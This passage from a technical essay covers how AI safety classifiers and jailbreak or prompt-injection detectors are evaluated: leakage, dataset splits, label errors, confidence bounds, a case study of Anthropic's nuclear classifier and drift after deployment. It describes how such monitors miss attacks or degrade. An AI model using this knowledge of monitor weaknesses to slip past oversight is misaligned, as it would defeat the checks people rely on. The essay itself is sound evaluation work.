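| Synthetic items | "One model wrote the training items; a different model and 12 chemists wrote the test items, with no shared templates." |
| Threshold | "We chose the threshold on 20,000 separate validation items and did not change it after seeing the test results." |
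| Repeated revision | "We tested 14 versions on a development set, then scored the final version once on the test set." |
| Public benchmarks | "We found 3% of the test items in our training data; without them the detection rate is 91% instead of 92%." |

### Random splits and harder ones

A random split estimates performance on more items like those already collected. Other splits keep related items together in either the training set or the test set, which makes the test harder.

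| Split by | What the classifier has not seen | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random item | the individual item | performance on more of the same material |
| Source | the whole dataset or platform | performance on material collected elsewhere |
| Template | the wording pattern and its variants | whether detection survives new phrasing |
| Author | anything by the same person | performance on new users or attackers |
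| Date | anything written after a cut-off | performance on later material |
| Attack family | a whole method of attack | performance on methods nobody trained it for |

Splitting by author matters most when a few testers have each submitted many attacks, since each tester has favourite phrases and tricks. Splitting by date most closely matches use after release, but it needs reliable dates, and old prompts may reappear later. Many datasets lack the records needed for these splits. Boulila and colleagues, for instance, could not check for shared authors, discussion threads or dates.

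In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared random splits with splits by source. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and ordinary prompts. The classifiers were simple statistical models that used a language model's internal activations as input. In the first test, Fomin divided the prompts at random into five parts and tested the classifiers on each part after training them on the other four. In the second, Fomin trained them on all the datasets except one and tested them on the one left out, counting two similar datasets as a single dataset.

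With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, the area under the ROC curve was 0.996 in the random test and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Across four underlying models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. Fomin also measured accuracy on the official test items of each of six datasets after training on other items from the same dataset, and compared it with accuracy when the whole dataset was held out.

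| Dataset | Same dataset in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary business email) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (prompt injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

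The false positive rate on the Enron emails, all of which are benign, rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two columns use different samples of each dataset, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase.

The gap may exist partly because eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts. A classifier can get the label right on these by recognising the dataset, and a second classifier could identify the dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. But the gap was also 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

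Holding out a whole attack family can make the test harder still. The classifier caught 71.1% of plainly harmful requests when Fomin held out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when both datasets of such requests were held out together. For jailbreaks, the same change made almost no difference (70.8% against 69.8%), probably because the two jailbreak datasets have less in common.

The classifiers in this experiment are simpler than many commercial systems, and a held-out public dataset may be easier or harder than real traffic. For a developer with plenty of its own traffic, a random sample of that traffic might also be more relevant than somebody else's benchmark. The choice of test set should depend on the claim. A random split can support a claim about familiar traffic, but a claim that the classifier catches new attacks needs a test on whole sources or attack families that were kept out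 of training.

### Whose definition of harm?

The reference label depends on a written policy. One policy might treat a question about how a nerve agent affects the body as harmful, while another might prohibit only questions about making it. Two careful labellers with different policies will disagree, and a classifier built for one policy will appear to make errors under the other.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, criticise existing benchmarks for using definitions that each organisation made up. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight areas, including finance, law and cybersecurity, and extracted over 1,000 rules. They then used language models to write unsafe examples that break a given rule and safe examples on the same topic. One of the 19 classifiers they tested, Meta's LlamaGuard 4, caught 75.9% of the unsafe examples for cybersecurity but only 3.4%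 of those based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

The 3.4% figure matters to a company that wants to enforce data protection rules. It is a much weaker measure of how well LlamaGuard 4 applies the policy it was built for, because the test does not separate ordinary errors from differences between the two policies. Written rules at least let a reader see which items are in dispute. A report should therefore publish the labelling policy, or a summary if the details are sensitive, and state whether the classifier's developers worked from the same one.

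How a benchmark counts borderline verdicts can matter as much as the policy itself. Qwen3Guard has three verdicts: safe, unsafe and controversial. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) counted "controversial" as unsafe, which gave the 4B version a detection rate of 84.0% and first place among 14 classifiers. Counting it as safe would have lowered the detection rate to 46.8% and put the classifier tenth, but raised its precision from 68.8% to 89.1%.

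### Who labelled the items, and did they agree?

A report should specify how many labellers there were, what expertise they had, whether they work for the developer and whether they could see the classifier's output. It should also describe how they settled disagreements. Dropping disputed items makes a test easier, because classifiers often get those items wrong.

The plain percentage of agreement has the same weakness as accuracy: it can be high merely because harm is rare. Suppose two people label 1,000 items, each marks 10 as harmful, and they have only four of those in common. They agree on 98.8% of all items. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

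kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 98.02%, so kappa is only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

Published figures for agreement between labellers vary widely. Oblakov and colleagues cite values of 0.55 to 0.72 on a related measure for WildGuard, a public dataset and classifier, and about 74% plain agreement for Aegis. They have no figure for their own training data, which inherited its labels from earlier datasets. Young reports a very high kappa of 0.89 for the 145 new prompts. Yet in one of them, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database, which a real employee might well ask. High agreement shows that the labellers applied a rule consistently, but the rule may be questionable.

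### Labels from another model

Human labelling is slow, and for some material it is distressing, so many test sets take their labels from another model. Harsh and colleagues drew 85% of their 79,331 test items from a collection that an automated tool had scored for toxicity. They labelled an item unsafe if its score was above 0.5, then tried other cut-offs without changing the texts or the classifier. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of test items labelled unsafe from 90.6% to 24.5%. The share of unsafe items that Qwen3Guard detected rose from 71.2% to 92.3%, and its precision fell from 96.5% to 33.8%.

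If a model labels the test set and also supplied the classifier's training labels, the classifier may miss the same harmful items as the model, and the test will count those misses as correct. A report should state the labelling model's name, version, instructions and cut-off, and compare its labels with those of qualified people on a random sample.

### How label errors distort a low false positive rate

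A small share of wrong labels can make a low false positive rate look much higher than it is. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of benign items and detects 95% of harmful ones. An evaluator runs it on 100,000 items labelled benign, of which 500 (0.5%) are actually harmful. The classifier would flag about 475 of the harmful items and 100 of the benign ones, so the measured false positive rate would be about 0.58% instead of 0.1%.

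| | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truly benign | 99,500 | about 100 |
| Harmful but labelled benign | 500 | 475 |
| Total labelled benign | 100,000 | about 575 |

The measured false positive rate is about 0.57%, nearly six times the true rate, because 83% of the supposed false alarms are harmful items that the classifier correctly flagged but the test set mislabelled. A worse classifier that caught only half of the mislabelled harmful items would have a lower measured rate, 0.35%.

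Labelling benign items as harmful lowers the measured detection rate. If 5% of the items labelled harmful are benign, a classifier that detects 95% of harm appears to detect about 90%.

### Correcting for imperfect labels

The standard correction comes from epidemiology. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen showed how to estimate the true prevalence of a disease from an imperfect screening test. Applied to labels, it gives the true share of harmful items:

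true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that the labeller marks as harmful, and specificity is the share of benign items that the labeller marks as benign. If a labeller with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity marks 2% of items as harmful, the estimated true share is 1.1%. If the specificity were 98%, the estimate would be zero, so an error of one percentage point in the labeller's specificity can change the estimate substantially.

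The same algebra corrects a classifier's error rates. Let e be the share of items labelled benign that are in fact harmful, and f the share of items labelled harmful that are in fact benign. The classifier flags a share b of the items labelled benign and a share h of those labelled harmful. Then:

false positive rate = ((1 − f) × b − e × h) / (1 − e − f)

detection rate = ((1 − e) × h − f × b) / (1 − e − f)

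In the example, e is 0.5%, f is zero, b is 0.57% and h is 95%. These values give the true false positive rate of 0.1%. But the evaluator has to know e very precisely. An estimate of 0.4% would give a false positive rate of 0.20%, and an estimate of 0.6% would give 0.005%. Estimating e to within 0.1 percentage points would take expert review of about 20,000 items, and experts make mistakes too.

The correction also assumes that the classifier does as well on mislabelled items as on correctly labelled ones. This is often false, because the labeller and the classifier can both miss the same subtle request. If the classifier catches only half of the mislabelled harmful items but 95% of the others, the formula gives a false positive rate of −0.13%, which is impossible. With a smaller gap between those two catch rates, the formula would give a plausible but wrong figure.

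When false positives are rare, rechecking the flagged items is usually better. In the example, that means reviewing about 575 items instead of 20,000. The reviewers should also get some unflagged items, without being told which were flagged, so that the classifier's output does not influence them.

Rechecking labels only where the classifier disagrees with them can raise its score but never lower it, because the review misses items on which the label and the classifier are both wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes most of its classifier's apparent misses to wrong benchmark labels, which may be right, but a review of those misses alone would have this bias. Evaluators should also recheck a random sample of the items on which label and classifier agree, and publish the error rates from before and after the corrections.

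## How much can a small test set show?

Even with correct labels and no leakage, a test can only rule out error rates high enough that errors would likely have appeared in it. A classifier that wrongly flags one benign item in 1,000 will usually get through 80 benign items without a mistake, so a test of that size usually can't distinguish it from a classifier that never wrongly flags anything. The "96% accuracy" that Anthropic announced for its nuclear classifier appears to rest on a test with about 80 benign items.

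### How Anthropic tested its nuclear classifier

Anthropic built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear stockpile, and announced it in August 2025. NNSA staff first spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous answers out of it. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators for telling conversations about weapons development from benign ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, and Anthropic turned it into a classifier.

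For the test, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated "hundreds" of synthetic ones from them, some harmful and some benign. It ran these through the classifier and shared the results with NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic revised its approach in response to NNSA's feedback and repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. The published results were:

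- a detection rate of 94.8%
- no false positives
- 96.2% of all labels correct

The short version of the Anthropic announcement gave only the accuracy, and a longer post gave all three figures. The error rates were easy to mix up even when they were published. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* carries a correction because it first described the 5.2% of harmful conversations that the classifier missed as benign conversations flagged by mistake.

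Anthropic used synthetic prompts because both it and NNSA could look at them. NNSA had to keep some of its information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so neither could simply hand over real material.

The announcement doesn't specify whether the final figures come from prompts that weren't used in the revisions. Axios writes that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. Any reuse of the same prompts probably made the results too favourable. The rest of this calculation assumes that every test prompt was new to the classifier.

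### The counts behind the percentages

Anthropic did not publish the number of harmful and benign prompts, but simple arithmetic on its percentages gives a good idea of both. With no false positives, every wrong label was a missed harmful prompt. Misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so:

share of harmful prompts = 3.8% / 5.2% = 73%

Rounding in the published figures allows anything from about 71% to 75%. In a test of 300 prompts, about 80 would be benign.

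The counts also have to be whole numbers, which narrows things down further. The smallest test with more than 300 prompts that fits all three percentages has 12 missed harmful prompts and between 79 and 91 benign ones. This is one combination that fits:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 220 | 12 | 232 |
| Benign | 0 | 80 | 80 |

These counts are inferred, and the real ones may be somewhat larger. If the test had about 400 prompts, about 108 would be benign, which would not change the conclusions much.

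### What zero false positives can rule out

If a classifier's true false positive rate is p, the chance that it produces no false positives on n unrelated benign items is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 80 items, that chance is 92% at a true rate of 0.1% and 45% at 1%. It falls to 5%, the conventional limit for calling a result too unlikely to be luck, only when the true rate reaches about 3.7%.

To find that limit for any number of items, set the chance of a clean result to 5%:

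(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, and p is called the 95% upper bound. For 80 items, 3/n is 3.75% and the exact formula gives 3.7%. A classifier with a rate above 3.7% would produce at least one false positive in more than 95% of such tests. The bound isn't an estimate of the classifier's actual rate, which may be far lower. It also doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3.7%, since that probability would depend on what one believed before the test.

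Anthropic wrote that its results suggest the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning". Eighty clean items are too few to support this, because the test result is consistent with false positive rates from zero to 3.7%. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, precision could be anywhere from about 0.3% (one correct flag in nearly 400) to 100%.

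The 0.3% figure may be too low for this classifier. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, so the relevant prevalence is the share of harmful conversations among those on nuclear subjects, which could be much higher than the share among all conversations. If it were one in 100, the lowest precision consistent with the bound would be about 21%, so most flags could still be wrong.

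### How many benign items are enough?

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests in which a language model gives no harmful answers. Kaur calculates that a clean test needs 299 items to rule out a harmful-answer rate of 1%, 2,995 to rule out 0.1% and 29,956 to rule out 0.01%. The table shows what clean tests of roughly these sizes would mean for a classifier with a 94.8% detection rate if its false positive rate were at the upper bound.

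| Benign items, none flagged | Upper bound on false positive rate | False alarms per million benign conversations | Precision if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% | 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

Anthropic could not have come close to the lower rows by changing the mix of its prompts. Even if all 312 had been benign, a result with no false positives would only have supported a claim that the false positive rate was below about 1%. Still, a mix that is three-quarters harmful makes little sense for a classifier meant for almost entirely benign traffic. It gives a fairly good measure of the detection rate but a poor one of the false positive rate, on which precision mostly depends.

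These sizes also assume that the classifier produces no false positives in the test, but even a good classifier may well produce one. If its true false positive rate is 0.05%, half the limit of 0.1%, it has only a 22% chance of producing none on 3,000 items. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 4,700 items with one false positive and about 6,300 with two. A developer should plan for about 19,000 benign items to have an 80% chance of showing that this classifier's rate is below 0.1%. A test of that size can include up to 12 false positives and still support the claim.

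Claims of improvement need large samples too. Kaur calculates that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 3,700 items for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Running both versions on the same items usually takes fewer, because items that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, and the comparison can account for this. According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), such a paired comparison is more precise whenever the two sets of results are positively correlated.

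A company with real traffic can avoid most of the work of labelling 30,000 benign items. It can run the classifier on 30,000 random conversations and review only the flagged ones, of which there would be about three if the flag rate were 0.01%. Since the false positive rate can't exceed the flag rate, the company doesn't need to know which of the unflagged conversations were harmful. However, very few random conversations are about nuclear physics, so a claim that the classifier doesn't wrongly flag physicists and radiologists needs a separate sample of conversations like theirs.

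### Harmful items and the detection rate

The precision of a measured detection rate depends on the number of harmful items in the test set, and adding benign ones does not improve it. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the number of positives needed for a 95% confidence interval of a given width. If a classifier catches about 95% of positives, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points takes 93 positives, and estimating it to within 2.5 points takes 314. If it catches about 90%, the same margins require 145 and 562.

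The nuclear classifier detected 220 of 232 harmful prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 97% for its detection rate. It could therefore miss anywhere from about 3% to 9% of such prompts. This is precise enough to show that the classifier catches most prompts of the kind tested, but not that it beats another classifier that catches 93%.

### Related prompts count for less

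All the figures so far assume that the test items are independent, meaning that the result on one gives no information about the result on another. This is doubtful for the nuclear test, because Anthropic generated the prompts from NNSA's examples and didn't say how many examples there were. If ten prompts are variants of the same question about reactor fuel, a classifier that gets one right will probably get most of the others right too.

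Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if variants of the same seed (the original prompt behind them) are no more alike in their results than any other prompts, and 1 if they always have the same result. For n items in groups of m, the effective sample size is:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 30 seeds, 10 variants of each and a correlation of 0.5 between results on variants of the same seed, the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 prompts carry about as much information as 55 independent ones.

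Adding more variants per seed barely increases the effective size. With 20 variants per seed instead of 10, the test has 600 prompts but an effective size of only 57, and no number of variants would raise it above 60. Doubling the number of seeds to 60, with 10 variants each, also gives 600 prompts but raises the effective size to 109. A developer with a limited budget should spend it on new seeds.

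The correlation between related questions can be well above 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests language models on industrial maintenance, made about 45 questions from each rule in a set. Averaged across 30 models, the correlation between questions from the same rule was about 0.9. The design effect was about 40, so the whole benchmark provided about as much information as 130 independent questions. This increased the 95% margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

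When a test's questions fall into large groups, even a tiny correlation within each group can matter. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, into 14 subjects and compared pairs of models with neighbouring ranks. The typical correlation in the differences between paired models was only 0.001, but because each subject had about 859 questions, this gave a design effect of nearly 2. For one of the nine pairs, the design effect was 31.5. A developer has to measure the correlation to know how much the relatedness matters, because it can't tell from the way it built the test.

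Running the same item again adds even less information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times, and across the 21 settings reported for one benchmark, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. A report should not count repeated runs as extra test items. Kaur gives a case where repeated runs and test items are hard to separate. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, but testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. The share of prompts with a harmful response has a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but the share of responses that were harmful can't be calculated because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

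### Related prompts and a clean result

It is hard to measure how much false positives cluster when a test has none. The developer can instead compare the classifier's raw scores across variants, or use the correlation from a similar test. Sources differ on how to use the correlation. Anglin puts the effective sample size into standard formulas, with a further correction for a small number of groups, and the intervals performed well in simulations. But those simulations used classifiers that were about 90% accurate, which is far from zero errors. Kaur recommends modeling the clustering itself, for example with a beta-binomial model, in which each seed has its own error rate.

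The choice can make a considerable difference. Imagine that the 80 benign prompts came from eight seeds, with ten variants each and a correlation of 0.5. (The number of seeds is invented.) The upper bound on the false positive rate then depends on how one treats the variants:

| Treatment of the 80 benign prompts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 80 independent prompts | 3.7% |
| Beta-binomial model, correlation 0.5 | 12% |
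| Effective sample size in the exact formula | 19% |
| Eight seeds, each counted once | 31% |

The last row needs no estimate of the correlation. None of the eight seeds produced a false alarm in any variant, so the share of seeds that produce one could be as high as 31%, and the false positive rate per prompt can't be higher than that share. This bound is very cautious, but if a developer has no good estimate of the correlation, it is the one to report, next to the bound that treats the prompts as independent. It also gives the developer a reason to use many seeds.

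### Which interval should a report give?

The usual textbook interval for a percentage takes the measured rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

When a test finds no errors, the margin of error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% whether the test had 80 items or 80,000. Bowyer and colleagues single this out as a failure of the method, which relies on large samples. The method also does poorly in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

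Standard software includes better methods. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary. Anglin accepts Wilson and Clopper-Pearson but slightly prefers Agresti-Coull, which adds two successes and two failures before applying the textbook formula. Kaur asks for Clopper-Pearson. For a test of 80 items with no errors, the two-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate is 4.5% with Clopper-Pearson, 4.6% with Wilson and 5.6% with Agresti-Coull, so in practice the choice of method matters much less than giving an interval at all.

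Clopper-Pearson seems the best default for a safety classifier's error rates. It is the only one of the three guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, and for a safety claim an interval that is slightly too wide does less harm than one that is too narrow. The guarantee matters most for one-sided bounds. The one-sided Wilson bound for the same clean test is 3.3%, but a classifier with that error rate would make no errors on the test about 7% of the time, more than the 5% a 95% bound should allow. The rule of three is a simplified form of the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, so a report that uses it should specify "one-sided".

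F1 is not a simple proportion, so none of these formulas works for it. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which resamples the test items many times and measures how much the score varies. Both papers found that the basic bootstrap's intervals are too narrow on small tests. Anglin corrects this by adding one imaginary item to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix, while Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model of the four counts.

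A good report on the nuclear classifier would have been barely longer than what Anthropic published. With the inferred counts, it would have read something like this: "The classifier flagged 220 of 232 harmful prompts (94.8%; 95% interval 91% to 97%) and none of 80 benign prompts (one-sided 95% upper bound 3.7%). We generated the prompts from [number] seeds, and the bounds are wider if variants of the same seed count as related."

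Some researchers already write this way. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), on a method for evaluating AI systems, reports no false alarms among 20 components, gives 13.9% as the upper limit on the false-alarm rate, and warns that this does not mean "the evaluator has no false positives". The paper also reports no false alarms in 54 combinations of component and operating condition, which would have lowered the limit to 5.4%, but it treats that count as descriptive only and bases its conclusion on the 20 components. It set the highest acceptable limit, 20%, in advance.

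### The classifier on real conversations

At the time of the announcement, Anthropic was already running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. On this traffic, the classifier did produce false positives, flagging some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East that had brought nuclear weapons into the news. A second stage, which summarizes several flagged conversations and reviews them together, correctly classified these as harmless discussion of current affairs.

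These false alarms are consistent with the test result, since a true rate well below 3.7% would produce plenty of them in heavy traffic, but they contradict the suggestion that the system would not flag legitimate discussions. They were also related to one another, much like variants of a seed. A single news story can lead thousands of people to ask similar questions in the same week, so even a very large sample from a quiet month may be a poor guide to the false positive rate during a crisis.

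The second stage helps users, because a flag that a later review clears may never affect them. But the published error rates are for the classifier alone, while the deployed system also includes the review. A review that clears false alarms can also clear some harmful conversations by mistake, and Anthropic gives no figure for how often this happens.

The other piece of evidence came about by accident, when the classifier flagged deliberately harmful prompts from Anthropic's own red team, which was running routine tests without knowing the classifier was on. The testers could not have chosen prompts to suit it, so this was a fairer check than one staged for the announcement. But they also weren't trying to evade it, as a determined attacker would. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts there were. If there were ten and the classifier caught them all, the true detection rate could still be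 as low as 74% under the rule for clean results.

### Was synthetic data good enough?

Anthropic acknowledges that its synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, whereas real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to imitate. This is a more serious limitation than the size of the test. The 3.7% bound applies only to benign prompts like those Anthropic generated. Testing more of them would lower the bound, but it still wouldn't apply to other kinds of prompts.

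Kaur puts the point in its strongest form. A clean test sets no upper limit at all on the error rate in real use unless there is some reason to think that the test items resemble real ones. The errors could all fall on a kind of input that is almost absent from the test and common in practice, as questions about a crisis in the news may have been here. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. (This covers ordinary use only. The test prompts may be closer to what attackers write.)

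Anthropic's reasons for using synthetic harmful prompts are convincing, since real ones are scarce and NNSA could not have handed over classified examples. Its reasons for using synthetic benign prompts are weaker. According to FedScoop, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company protected privacy by generating prompts instead of using real conversations. Privacy is a good reason not to show users' conversations to a government agency, but Anthropic was already scoring real conversations with the classifier. It could have published how many it scored, how many the classifier flagged and how many of those flags the second stage cleared, without revealing what anyone had written.

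There may be further unpublished results. The Frontier Model Forum, which was to receive Anthropic's approach, releases material on nuclear threats only after experts have reviewed it, according to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*.

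## Do the error rates hold once the classifier is in use?

A test result describes one version of a classifier on one set of items. Anthropic's nuclear classifier, for example, had no false positives in its test but flagged harmless conversations about the Middle East once it was running on real traffic. Error rates can change after release because users start asking different things, because the developer changes the classifier or the model it guards, or because people try to avoid detection, and each of these causes needs its own checks.

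| Cause of change | What to publish | When to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Users' requests change | dates of the test items and of the latest recheck | at a stated interval, and after a major news event, a launch in a new market or a jump in the flag rate |
| The developer changes the system | versions of the classifier and the guarded model, the threshold, and results on the same items before and after | before every change goes live |
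| People try to avoid detection | testers' skill, hours and access, the number of attempts, and the definition of a failure | at a stated interval, and whenever someone finds a new way past the classifier |

### When the traffic changes

Distribution shift is a difference between a classifier's test data and the data it processes in use. A change in the share of harmful requests affects precision, but a change in the requests themselves can also affect the error rates.

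To see how fast a detector's error rates change, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The timing is partly simulated, since the team drew some of each day's jailbreaks from a website in proportion to users' votes. They also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector, so deliberate attempts to evade it might have raised the miss rate faster.

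Retraining a jailbreak detector every week on its own labels cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones. If they don't, the detector labels them benign and is then trained on those wrong labels. Because the detector changes every week, a published error rate applies to only one week's version and needs a date.

An automatic alarm can prompt a new test between scheduled ones. An alarm that tracks only the share of traffic blocked can't detect harm that the classifier misses. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, instead trained small models to estimate, from a classifier's internal state, how likely each of its verdicts is to be wrong. They then added ten categories of harm, one at a time, to the traffic of an open classifier, gradually raising the share of added items from zero to 30%.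 An alarm based on these estimates went off in all 100 runs, typically when the added items made up 11.5% of traffic and about 420 of them had arrived. If one exchange in 10,000 on a service is harmful, even a tenfold increase would raise the share to only 0.1%, so an alarm of this kind suits common abuse better than rare, catastrophic misuse.

Sandoval and Topcu also defined a successful repair in advance. On fresh labelled items, the repaired system had to come within fixed tolerances of its earlier rates of detection and wrongful blocking. It did so in 79 of 100 cases within the labelling budget. A developer can publish a rule like this along with the conditions that trigger a new test.

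### When the developer changes the system

An update to the guarded model can change the classifier's error rates even if the classifier stays the same, especially when the classifier reads the model's internal activations. Users would complain about the fifteenfold rise in false positives that Shire and Kim found. But another update they tested, between two versions of a small Mistral chat model, cut the detection rate from 73.8% to 36.5% and false positives by about 95%, so users would have noticed only fewer interruptions.

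Shire and Kim ran 18 such tests on 16 public updates. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. Eight of these eleven changes came from a group of updates that mostly replaced a raw language model with its chat version, a bigger step than most product updates. Across 156 comparisons at different layers of the models, a check based on the area under the ROC curve caught only 1.9% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved, while a count of the stored benign prompts flagged by the updated system caught 93.6%.

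Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a much more severe failure. Slight changes to the numbers that a toxicity classifier read made it no better than guessing, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. But the changes were artificial noise, and Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may behave differently. The updates in Shire and Kim's tests did, as they made the threshold unreliable but hardly affected the ranking of the scores. The finding about confidence still matters, because a developer who monitors only average confidence could miss a complete failure.

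Sahoo and colleagues want developers to retrain the classifier with every model update. Shire and Kim's results suggest that resetting the threshold is often enough to fix the false positives. Resetting it with stored benign prompts brought the false positive rate back to within 2% of its target, on average, in all nine cases of the first group. But this doesn't guarantee the old detection rate, which in one case was 71.3% before the update and 62.6% after the reset. The developer therefore also needs a private set of labelled harmful prompts to run through each new version.

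*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of items and on a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. It also proposes reporting the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions. This catches changes that don't show up in the error rates. For example, if two versions each miss 50 of 1,000 harmful items but have no misses in common, the outcome differs for 100 items, which someone should review.

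These tests should cover the whole live system. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could let harmful requests through, no matter how good the classifier was.

### Why missed harm is hard to count

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges. Its classifier flags 500, and reviewers confirm that 50 of them are harmful, so precision is 10%. The detection rate is unknown because nobody has reviewed the other 999,500 exchanges. If reviewers confirm only 25 cases in the next million, there may be half as many harmful exchanges, or the classifier may be catching half the share it caught before.

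The developer then reviews a random sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges and finds no harm. By the rule of three, as many as 3 in 10,000 unflagged exchanges could still be harmful, or about 300 in total. The lowest detection rate consistent with the sample is:

50 / (50 + 300) = 14%

The detection rate could be as high as 100%, if the classifier missed no cases. If reviewers had found one harmful exchange in the sample, the estimate would have been about 100 missed cases and a detection rate of 33%, so the result can depend on one reviewer's judgement of one conversation.

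To narrow the range enough to show that the classifier caught at least half of the harm, the developer would have to review about 57,000 unflagged exchanges without finding any harm. To show that it caught at least 90%, the developer would have to review about 390,000.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated the sample sizes for social media, where harm is more common. Estimating the share of harmful posts to within a fifth of its true value takes about 1,500 random posts if 5.9% are harmful, but about 96,000 if 0.1% are. In a study of six Reddit forums, they could use just 400 labelled comments per forum because personal attacks made up 1.5% to 7% of the visible comments. They estimated that moderators removed 10% of the attacks on a politics forum and 84% on a legal advice forum. Both figures are probably too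 high, since they counted every removed comment as an attack.

Waymo, which develops driverless cars, has the same difficulty with rare safety events in its driving records. According to *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023), the company sets its automatic detectors to flag very generously and has people review the results. An AI developer could likewise use a second, lower threshold only to select exchanges for review. The developer would find more of the missed harm but could still not measure what remained below the lower threshold. Waymo's calculation assumes that its detectors miss nothing.

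### Sampling by classifier score

A random sample consists almost entirely of harmless exchanges. Wei and colleagues recommend dividing the unflagged items into bands by classifier score and reviewing more items in the bands where the verdict is less certain. The developer then weights each band's result by the band's size. The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor, although poor scores reduce the labelling by less. In the Reddit study, the method reduced the labelling needed by 15% to 42%.

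The method has a serious limitation when harm is very rare. Suppose 9,500 of the unflagged exchanges scored just below the threshold and the other 990,000 scored low. The developer again reviews 10,000 exchanges, this time 5,000 from each band.

| Score | Unflagged exchanges | Reviewed | Found harmful | Missed cases in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 9,500 | 5,000 | 20 | about 38 |
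| Low | 990,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 to about 590 |

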